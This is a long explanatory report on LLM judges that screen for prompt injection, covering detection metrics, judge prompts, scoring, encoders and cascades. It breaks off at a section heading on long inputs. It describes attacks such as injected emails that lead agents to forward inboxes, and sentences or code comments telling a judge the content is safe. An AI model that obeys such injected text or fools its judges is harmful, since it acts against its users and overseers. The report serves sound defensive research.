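# How reliably LLM judges detect prompt injection, and how to measure what they miss

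## Prompt injection and the judge placed in front of it

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that tries to redirect the model from its assigned task. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes a plausible continuation of the text it is given. When that text contains an instruction, a well-trained model continues it with a response to the instruction. Companies now use LLMs to build assistants, as well as agents, which can also take actions such as searching the web, sending messages or editing files. These systems read a lot of text written by strangers. An LLM judge is a language model that examines such text, or an action that an agent proposes after reading it, and decides whether to let it through. Anyone who relies on a judge needs to know how often it lets an attack pass, which is hard to measure.

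Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The supplier writes that a delivery has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and further down asks any AI assistant to end the summary with a pancake recipe. That request is the injection, and it succeeds if the assistant ends the summary with a recipe. The assistant is the target model, meaning the model or agent that a judge would protect.

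A recipe is harmless, but an attacker could use the same route to ask the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

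The pancake request is an indirect injection, because it sits in a document that the assistant reads for a user. Web pages, calendar entries and the output of software tools can also carry indirect injections. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with the first academic treatment of direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). A defence against direct injection has to treat the user as a possible attacker, but the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection and may never see the injected text.

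### Why the model has no firm boundary

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email pasted in by the application as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains the problem by comparing it with an older flaw. Many websites once built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could change the command by typing a fragment of SQL, the database's command language. Engineers fixed this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the text as part of the command.

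Nothing equivalent exists for a language model. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and an instruction looks much the same whether the developer or the supplier wrote it. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), text that a tool returns to an agent can therefore redirect the model as easily as text that the user typed.

Developers can add an imperfect boundary by marking the untrusted text or by training the model to give priority to its standing instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Hines and colleagues (2024) in which a marking method called spotlighting cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the target model does what the attacker wanted) from over 50% to below 2%. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Help Net Security's *Prompt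 injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports the view of the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, that training helps but does not protect sufficiently by itself. Both methods make the model less likely to follow the supplier's sentence, but it still can.

### From matching strings to judging meaning

If the target model cannot keep instructions and data apart, the obvious next step is to look for injections before they do damage. The simplest filter takes little compute and searches for known strings, such as stock phrases that tell a model to disregard what came before. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) says that pattern matching has high precision on known attacks and adds almost no delay, but is brittle against new phrasings. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says that such patterns also miss attacks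 in languages other than English. It finds that a more flexible method, which compares each input with a store of past attacks, misses attacks whose meaning resembles nothing in the store. David C makes the general point that a blocklist cannot cover the infinitely many ways an attacker can rephrase a request.

The pancake request need not contain any suspicious words, so a better filter would have to recognise from its meaning that someone other than the user is telling the assistant to do something unrelated to summarising an email. Semantic detection tries to do this. *AttackEval* (2026) tests an email assistant with successive levels of detection. The first uses a keyword blocklist, the second checks for structural oddities such as encoded text, and the third analyses intent and flags tasks unrelated to email.

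Some semantic detectors are encoder classifiers, small models that return a score and do not follow instructions. Others are LLM judges, which can take a written description of what to look for. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds LLM-based filters effective at capturing nuance but often expensive, because each check requires an additional model call. Expense is one reason string matching is still used. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for injections using 3,963 known indicator phrases, because the researchers judged model-based detection too expensive, but this method can only find attacks that resemble those already on the list.

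*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) compared rule-based scanners with LLM classifiers on software installation documents, where harmless text is full of commands, file paths and web links. The scanners raised so many alarms that they were hard to use. The LLM classifiers, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, raised fewer but missed most of the indirect injections. Those are older models and the researchers gave them only a minimal prompt, so the result is a lower bound on what LLM judges can do. But in an installation guide, a malicious instruction can look like an ordinary one even to a careful reader.

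### Three places to put a judge

A judge can check a text before the target model reads it, an action before it runs, or an output after the target model writes it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends controls at all three points: injection filters and semantic analysis on inputs, a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution, and monitoring of agents' outputs.

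In the first position, the judge reads the supplier's email and can withhold it from the assistant. This is the earliest chance to stop an attack, but the judge has to decide from the text alone, without knowing whether the assistant would have obeyed it. The judge also has to be given the text that contains the attack. The first layer of the *Layered Security Framework* screens only what the user types, so a separate layer has to cover attacks in retrieved documents.

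A judge in the second position looks at what the agent is about to do. If the email has led the agent to try to forward the inbox, the judge sees a proposal to send private messages to a stranger when the user asked for a summary. That mismatch may be much easier to spot than the sentence that caused it. This judge would miss the pancake recipe, because writing a summary involves no separate action. A judge in the third position, which reads the finished summary before the user does, would have to catch it. By then, any action the agent took along the way has already happened.

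The positions also differ in what counts as an attack. If the assistant reads the email and ignores the request, the first judge still missed an attack by letting the email through, while the second judge had no attack to detect. Two judges in different positions can therefore have quite different detection rates on the same hundred emails, even if neither is better.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

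Each decision a judge makes falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 documents, 100 of which contain injections. It flags 90% of the injections and 1% of the harmless documents.

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries an injection | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
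| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The standard rates are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the judge flags: 90/100, or 90%. Some papers call it the true-positive rate (TPR).
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real attacks that the judge lets through: 10/100, or 10%. It always equals one minus recall.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the judge flags: 99/9,900, or 1%.
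- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: 90/189, or about 48%.
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks: 100/10,000, or 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not on this list because it can rank a useless filter above the judge. The judge decides 90 + 9,801 = 9,891 cases correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%. A filter that flags nothing decides 9,900 correctly, an accuracy of 99%. The filter scores higher because accuracy treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, and harmless documents outnumber attacks 99 to 1.

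Accuracy also barely falls when a judge gets much worse at catching attacks. If recall in the example drops from 90% to 12.5% and the false-positive rate stays the same, the judge misses about 88 attacks instead of 10, but its accuracy only falls from 98.9% to 98.1%. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several detectors, including an LLM judge, on a mixture of benchmarks chosen to differ from what the detectors were tuned on. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall ranged from 0.9% to the 12.5% used above. The mixture was deliberately hard, and the paper does not present the result as a universal ranking. Still, 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is a generous assumption for unfamiliar documents.

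Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.01, this gives the 48% above. If only one document in a thousand carries an injection, precision drops to about 8%, and a reviewer will find eleven false alarms for every attack. In the benchmark mixture of *From Detection to Decision*, 88.2% of the inputs were attacks, and at that base rate the same judge would have a precision of 99.9%. Only the base rate differs between these cases, so precision on an attack-heavy benchmark is a poor guide to precision on an ordinary inbox.

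Recall and the false-positive rate depend on each other, but not on the base rate in this way. Many detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports a severe case of this tradeoff in released detectors tested on the outputs of an agent's tools. At their default thresholds, the detectors caught many injections but flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, they missed almost every injected output.

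An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no such dial, but the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a small model used as a judge had 11.0% recall on indirect injections and a 1.4% false-positive rate with a plain prompt. When the prompt cast it as a security analyst, recall rose to 93.0% and the false-positive rate to 18.9%. On the 10,000 documents above, the judge with the second prompt would catch 93 injections and raise roughly 1,870 false alarms. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a judge that flags everything has 100% recall.

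### Reduced risk and guaranteed safety

The judge in the example is useful because it cuts the number of injected documents reaching the target model from 100 to 10. But recall is an average over the attacks tested, while a guarantee would have to cover every input, including those nobody has written yet. The parameterised query can offer a guarantee because the database is built to keep commands separate from data. A judge has no such built-in separation. It is usually a language model itself, reading the same untrusted text with nothing to keep instructions and data apart.

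The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. David C, writing for the NCSC, thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in a June talk.

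In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, and practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach public databases because teams fight injection hard. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that the threat is smaller than practitioners think.

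OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do then. One such limit is Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Under this rule, an agent that works without human approval may do at most two of three things: read private data, take in text from untrusted sources, and send information to the outside world. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

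## How LLM judges are built and what they are shown

A developer can turn an ordinary language model into a judge by writing a prompt. Suppose a judge screens the supplier's email, with its request for a pancake recipe, before the assistant reads it. The application gives the judge a single input that begins with the developer's instructions, which describe the job and define an injection. The email comes next, between a pair of markers, with a warning to examine the text between them and not follow any instructions in it. The input ends with a question, such as whether the text contains injected instructions, and the permitted answers. If the judge answers "Yes", the application withholds the email from the assistant.

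The judge's accuracy depends partly on what else the developer includes in its prompt. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that received only the text and a short question, without the user's task. The judge ran on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and flagged between 89% and 100% of harmless texts, depending on the kind of text. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the user's task, the action the agent proposes and a numbered list of rules. Under one rule, harmless instructions that the agent needs for the user's task are not injections. A judge can apply that rule only if it knows the task. For example, an agent needs to act on an email's request for a recipe if the user asked it to answer the email, but not if the user asked for a summary.

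The markers around the email are only tokens, so the email can also contain a sentence aimed at the judge. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that adding such a sentence to attacks made a small judge miss more of them.

The format of the judge's answer matters because a program has to act on it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PromptArmor, a defence that asks an LLM to copy out any injection so that software can find and delete it. The LLM sometimes also explained where the injection was, which made the deletion less reliable until they reworded the prompt.

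### Getting a score out of the judge

Even a judge that answers only yes or no can supply a score. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The developer can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and combine them:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.57, the score is 0.05. The judge would answer "No", but a developer who set the threshold at 0.04 would still block the email.

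Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, as a judge and took its scores from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it for every other kind of text. The judge missed 31.2% of direct injections and 80.5% of injections that sat inside a document and changed the form of the output, for example by asking for a translation. It still scored a random one of these injected documents higher than a random harmless document about 91% of the time. Its scores on both kinds of document were so low that the threshold was far too strict, flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. A score of 0.05 may therefore be a useful warning even though it does not mean a 5% chance of an attack.

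The alternative is to ask the judge how confident it is. *SilentCall* (2026) tested judges on malicious actions by agents with hidden backdoors, which are behaviours somebody has planted in a model. A judge with two billion parameters stated a confidence of 0.0 for one correct block and 0.95 for two other correct blocks. A developer who ignored blocks with a stated confidence below 0.5 would have discarded the first one.

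Stated confidences also cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the five most common values made up 92% of the confidences that Qwen3-32B stated on four datasets. Moving a threshold within the gap between two of those values therefore changes almost no decisions. The paper proposes averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by the probabilities of their digits. This reduced the share of the top five values to 1% and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, at 1.7 times the cost. Even then, a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

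Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence is always the better measure. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), either can match a model's real accuracy when the other does not. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is usually worse than token probabilities for models trained with reinforcement learning. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that such comparisons depend on details that papers often omit, such as the exact prompt used to get the probabilities. All three papers study LLM confidence in general, not prompt injection. Token probabilities still look like the better starting point for a judge, because they vary smoothly and require no extra output.

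### Making the judge reason first

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, built a judge for public-service chatbots in Singapore. The judge must write out its reasoning in fixed steps before it gives a verdict. It first sets aside any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel. It then assigns the remaining request to a category, such as an ordinary workflow instruction or an attempt to bypass safety rules, and rates the potential harm. Next, it critiques its own draft verdict. Finally, it answers true or false with high, medium or low confidence. Software converts each answer to one of six scores, from 0.0 for "false, high confidence" to 1.0 for "true, high confidence".

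The test set had 770 harmless messages from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks from an automated system. Le and colleagues report precision instead of a false-positive rate, but the rate follows from the precision, the recall and these two counts.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.5 |
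| Judge on GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| ProtectAI's encoder classifier | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| Prompt Guard, Meta's encoder classifier | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the judge, and Prompt Guard, the encoder, raised the same number of false alarms, but the judge caught 146 attacks and the encoder caught 25. This gap may not carry over to the supplier's email, because the attacks were messages to a chatbot and many were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to produce something it should refuse. The same team wrote the judge's prompt and assembled the test set.

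The form itself seems to help. With every model tested, it achieved a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than OpenAI's Guardrails prompt, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence. But turning on the models' internal reasoning lowered F1 in every case. The Flash-Lite version, which is fast and fairly accurate, now runs in production.

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) divided the reasoning among three calls to a model. One call generates an argument that the text is an injection, another generates an argument that it is harmless, and a third gives a verdict based on both. Wu and Maslowski compared this arrangement with a single judge on 5,000 attack emails from a public challenge and 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections.

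| Model | Recall, single judge | Recall, CourtGuard | False-positive rate, single judge | False-positive rate, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms with Gemma and Llama but also detected fewer attacks. The tradeoff was especially poor with Llama, where recall fell by 45 percentage points and the false alarm rate by only four. With Phi, CourtGuard detected more attacks without raising more false alarms, but it still missed three quarters of the attacks. Wu and Maslowski tuned the prompts on Gemma and reused them for Llama and Phi, which might do better with prompts of their own.

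From reading the outputs, Wu and Maslowski guess that a single judge often assumes its verdict from the start, which may help it catch attacks. For Gemma and Llama, the results of the three-call design look much like those of a single judge with a stricter threshold, which would need only one call. The two arguments can be generated at the same time, but the verdict call can't start until both are finished, and each call to a local model can take several seconds.

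### Showing the judge what led to an action

AgentWatcher reduces the amount of text the judge has to read. Once the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher looks for the passages in the agent's input that most influenced that action. It does this using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. For each token of untrusted text, AgentWatcher averages the weights between that token and the tokens of the proposed action. It then finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, so the judge reads at most 630 tokens of untrusted text, however long the input was.

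If the email led the assistant to try to forward the inbox, those passages should include the sentence that caused this. The judge applies its rules, writes a short explanation, and either answers "No" or answers "Yes" and copies the injected text.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. These figures are not recall or false-positive rates. Even without a defence, 78% of the attacks failed, so a judge could miss all of those without affecting the attack success rate.

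Narrowing the input seems to have mattered less than the judge itself, since a version that read the whole input did equally well against the AgentDojo attacks. But narrowing helped on some longer texts, and in a code-completion test it cut the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%. Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands.

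### Removing the injection

A judge that blocks the supplier's email also keeps the user from learning that the delivery has moved to Thursday. DataFilter, a model with eight billion parameters, instead takes the user's instruction and the untrusted text and outputs the text with the injection removed. It would remove the request for a recipe and pass on the rest of the email.

To train DataFilter, Wang and colleagues started with 19,000 ordinary pairs of an instruction and a text. They inserted an instruction from one pair into the text of another, at the start, the end or a random point, and trained the model to write the text without the inserted instruction. They also included untouched texts so that the model would learn to copy harmless material in full. DataFilter needs the user's instruction because harmless text, such as a to-do list, can also contain commands.

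On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the target model, DataFilter reduced the success rate of the most effective of four attacks from 42.5% to 0.0% and kept the other three at or below 1.2%. It lowered ordinary performance by about 1% on average across two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks optimised by a program, and they expect that the most sophisticated attacks could still get through.

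DataFilter removes injections from the text instead of flagging them, so it has no recall or false-positive rate in the usual sense. Its misses are injections it leaves in, and its false alarms are harmless sentences it deletes. Wrong deletions could be hard to notice. If DataFilter deleted a line asking the user to confirm the delivery by Friday, the summary would omit it. DataFilter also has to write out the whole text, which takes longer than writing "Yes" or "No".

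### Checking whether the text redirects a model

Known-answer detection tests whether an email redirects a model, rather than asking the model to judge the email. The detector picks a random string, called the secret key, and instructs the model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, which is the email. If the model repeats the key, the detector treats the email as clean. If the model instead follows an instruction in the email, such as a request for a pancake recipe, the detector raises an alarm.

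An ordinary model sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key, which is a miss, and sometimes fails to repeat the key after harmless text, which is a false alarm. When Liu and colleagues tested known-answer detection on seven language tasks, it flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of the attacks that a program had optimised.

DataSentinel improves on this method by training the detector model to be easier to redirect, since a model that follows any injection is a more sensitive detector. The training alternates between two steps. The first step searches for injections that the current detector misses and that would still work on the target model. The second adjusts the detector to omit the key when it reads those injections but return it after harmless text. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks, although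 it did much worse in one test against an adaptive attacker. Each check took about 1.6 seconds.

Later tests on agents and long documents did not reproduce those results. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' DataFilter paper, the basic attack in one agent benchmark succeeded 34.8% of the time with DataSentinel and 34.4% without it. In the AgentWatcher paper, DataSentinel reduced performance on a retrieval task with long documents from 100% to 8% even without attacks, presumably because it blocked most of the harmless documents. Both teams were presenting rival defences, but that alone is unlikely to explain failures this large. A more likely reason is that the original tests used short texts, such as single sentences and text messages.

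### How encoder classifiers differ

A developer can change what a prompted judge looks for by editing its instructions, while an encoder classifier learns what counts as an attack from its training data. The classifier does not receive the user's request, and it may process only part of a long document. Biswas, for example, gave each of three encoders at most 512 tokens.

Encoders are much faster than LLM judges. The classifier in *SilentCall* took 29 milliseconds per check without a graphics processor, which was roughly 40 times faster than any judge in the study. Because an encoder does not follow instructions, an attacker cannot simply tell it what to answer. Adding the sentence that raised the miss rate of Biswas's judge made two encoders catch far more of the attacks.

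Accuracy is harder to compare because a detector can miss fewer injections by flagging more harmless text. On the injections that changed the form of the output, Biswas's judge missed 80.5%, while ProtectAI's encoder and the larger version of Prompt Guard each missed 69.3%. But ProtectAI's encoder flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents and Prompt Guard flagged 14.5%, compared with 0.1% for the judge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of Prompt Guard missed none of the optimised attacks but flagged between 60% and 100% of the harmless texts.

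### What a second detector adds

Since encoders are cheap, a developer might run one alongside a judge and block any text that either of them flags. An attack then gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of attacks. If B misses 70% of the attacks that A misses, both miss 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. Adding B then stops six more attacks in every hundred instead of sixteen. False alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag up to 2%.

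Detectors are unlikely to miss attacks independently, because some attacks are difficult for every detector. Suppose two detectors catch everything in one half of the attacks and miss 40% of the other half. Each misses 20% overall. Even if their misses within the difficult half are independent, 8% of all attacks (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past both, twice the 4% above. Biswas's results show this pattern, since the judge and all three encoders had their highest miss rates on the same type of injection.

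A developer who cares more about cost and false alarms may use a cascade, in which an encoder checks every text and a judge reviews only what the encoder flags. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses a two-stage classifier. If the judge can overturn a block, an attack gets through when either detector misses it. If each detector misses 20% of attacks, the cascade misses 36% when the misses are independent and 26% when one detector misses 70% of the attacks the other misses. Overlapping misses therefore reduce the number of attacks that get through a cascade, although they increase it when either detector can block a text on its own.

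*SilentCall* reports that a judge with 0.8 billion parameters made detection worse by approving two malicious actions that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both cases the user had asked about cloud-storage credentials, so the malicious commands resembled ones the task might need. Two larger judges blocked both actions.

Le and colleagues tested what they call a mixture of models, in which several judges score each text and the system flags it if a weighted average of their scores exceeds a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it to 0.901. The three judges together made roughly seven more correct decisions out of 929 than GPT-5.1 alone,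 but required two more model calls per text. Six of the ten pairs did worse than the better judge in the pair, and every group of four did worse than the best three judges within it.

In the mixture study, a judge's individual score was a poor guide to how much it would add to a group of judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was the weakest of the five judges, but adding it to the two GPT models raised F1, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash Preview lowered it. These differences are tiny and could be chance. Still, a developer can't tell from two separate recall figures how much a second detector would help, and has to run both detectors on the same attacks and count how many of the first one's misses the second one catches.

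## Why a judge misses injected instructions

Different detectors tend to miss the same attacks, so their misses probably have shared causes. Some causes come from the judge itself, such as its tendency to follow instructions. Others come from the developer's prompt or the amount of harmless text around the injection. A better prompt can correct a vague definition of an attack, but it can't keep the judge from reading the attacker's words.

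### The judge may obey the text it is judging

An attacker can include instructions for the judge as well as for the assistant, and the judge may follow them because it runs on a model trained to follow instructions. Biswas tested this by taking about 210 attacks and adding a short instruction that told the detector the content was safe.

| Detector | Missed, original attacks | Missed, with the added instruction |
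|---|---|---|
| Judge on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt Guard, larger version | 55.7% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 68.1% | 18.6% |

The rise of ten percentage points understates how much the added instruction changed the judge's verdicts. The judge had caught only about 60 of the original attacks, and it missed 31 of those once they carried the instruction. It also caught ten that it had missed before.

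According to Biswas, the encoders improved because the added sentence is full of commands, which make the whole text look more like an attack. The same sensitivity to vocabulary causes false alarms. Of the harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, ProtectAI's encoder flagged 46%, the larger Prompt Guard 19% and the judge 3%.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, but newer models can have the same problem. *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) reports that text in the input can steer the decisions of Jev, a recent model built for automated decisions.

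The strongest models may be harder to steer. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, with inserted comments assuring any AI reader that the code was safe. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without the comments and 67% with up to 20 of them. With a thousand comments, detection rose for several models, apparently because so much repetition looked suspicious. Cloudflare concluded that for most of the frontier models, such comments did more to expose the code than to hide it. The models were looking for malicious code and not for injections, but the comments were themselves injections aimed at a judge.

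Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code before a model reads it. This works because comments have no effect when the code runs, but software can't delete any part of an email as safely.

### Harmful wording can matter more than the instruction

A detector that has learned to look for scams or threats may find nothing to react to in a request for a pancake recipe.

Biswas examined this with an experiment that varied two things. The instruction was either harmful in content or harmless in wording, and it stood either alone or inside an ordinary document. The harmless-sounding instructions still tried to change the target model's behaviour. These are the average scores that three encoders gave, on a scale from 0 to 1:

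| Encoder | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful content, alone | Harmful content, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A good injection detector would score an instruction higher inside a document than alone. A request for a translation is ordinary when a user types it, but suspicious when it appears in a supplier's email and addresses the assistant. In five of the six comparisons, the instruction scored lower inside the document, and in the sixth its score rose only from 0.001 to 0.005.

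Documents are longer than bare instructions, so length alone might have lowered the scores. To check, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's encoder gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the ordinary text was hiding them, not the length. The larger Prompt Guard scored the instructions near zero throughout.

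Biswas concludes that the encoders react to content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. This describes the larger Prompt Guard well, since it scored harmful content much higher than harmless wording. It describes ProtectAI's encoder less well, because that encoder scored harmless-sounding instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones when the instructions stood alone. Its main weakness seems to be that it misses instructions hidden in a normal document.

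Attacks that looked harmless were not measurably weaker. When Biswas ran the injected documents through Qwen2.5-7B as a target model, the attacks that ProtectAI's encoder missed succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 46% for those it caught. For the larger Prompt Guard model, the attacks it missed succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those it caught. Either difference could be due to chance.

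The experiment with wording and documents covered only encoders, so it doesn't show why a judge misses an attack. But judges show signs of a similar weakness. In Biswas's main test, the judge missed 46.7% of injections that inserted scams or misinformation into documents, and 80.5% of those that only changed the form of the output. Both groups were tested with documents from the same pool and at the same threshold.

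Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *BrowseSafe++*. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, collected injections from live web pages and showed language models each page in several text formats, all of which contained the whole injection. In Markdown, a simple text format, recall fell by about four percentage points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. It fell by 14 to 16 points for three other types, including false claims about the agent's tools, because recognising them depended more on what surrounded the injection.

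Trained detectors can also miss attacks that appear in a different form from their training data. The training data for PIGuard, an open encoder, included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the InjecAgent benchmark, but only as short prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* placed all 62 in product names returned by a simulated shop's software. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack did not help it detect that attack in this unfamiliar setting. An encoder from Horizon-Labs caught every attack. Its training data included none of them, but its developers had trained it on text like the output of an agent's tools.

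### The judge may not know what counts as an injection

Whether a request in an email is an injection depends on what the user asked for, as the recipe example showed. A judge that knows the user's task can still miss attacks if its prompt describes them badly.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* gave two small judges the user's request along with each tool output. Their instructions were to flag any output that was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, but not ordinary requests between people. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, they caught only 15% and 8%.

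The results on BIPIA depended heavily on the attacker's goal. The judge on Qwen2.5-7B caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack on code, but only 1% of the injections that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. The question in the prompt was about actions, and the judge may not have classified a change to the answer as one.

The pancake request belongs to another BIPIA group, made up of injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but its developers had trained it on BIPIA inputs. Every other detector and judge in the comparison caught 39% or less, and most caught 20% or less. The study used only one judge prompt. A prompt that also asked about unrelated tasks might catch more of these injections, but would probably raise more false alarms.

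*When Benchmarks Lie* provides some evidence that the wording of a judge's prompt affects how many injections it misses. Naming indirect injection in the prompt as something to look for raised the recall of its Llama-3.1-8B judge from 11.0% to 23.5% and cut false alarms from 1.4% to 0.5%, so some of the original misses came from a poor description of the task. Three worked examples raised recall further, to 46.0%, but false alarms rose to 3.5%.

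The "security analyst" prompt reached 93.0% recall, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails taken from BIPIA, so it came close to flagging every email.

The same study trained a small classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. This classifier caught 68.2% of the injections, well above the rate for the judge with three examples, and had a false alarm rate of 3.4%. A model's internal state may therefore contain signs of an injection that its answer does not reflect. But the comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from many labelled attacks and the judge saw only three.

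More context does not help a detector that hasn't learned to use it. Sheltron, a small encoder, can accept the user's request as a separate input, although its documentation does not describe this use. On one agent benchmark, adding the request lowered Sheltron's recall from 20.1% to 9.0%, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate both with and without the request.

### Long inputs dilute the signal

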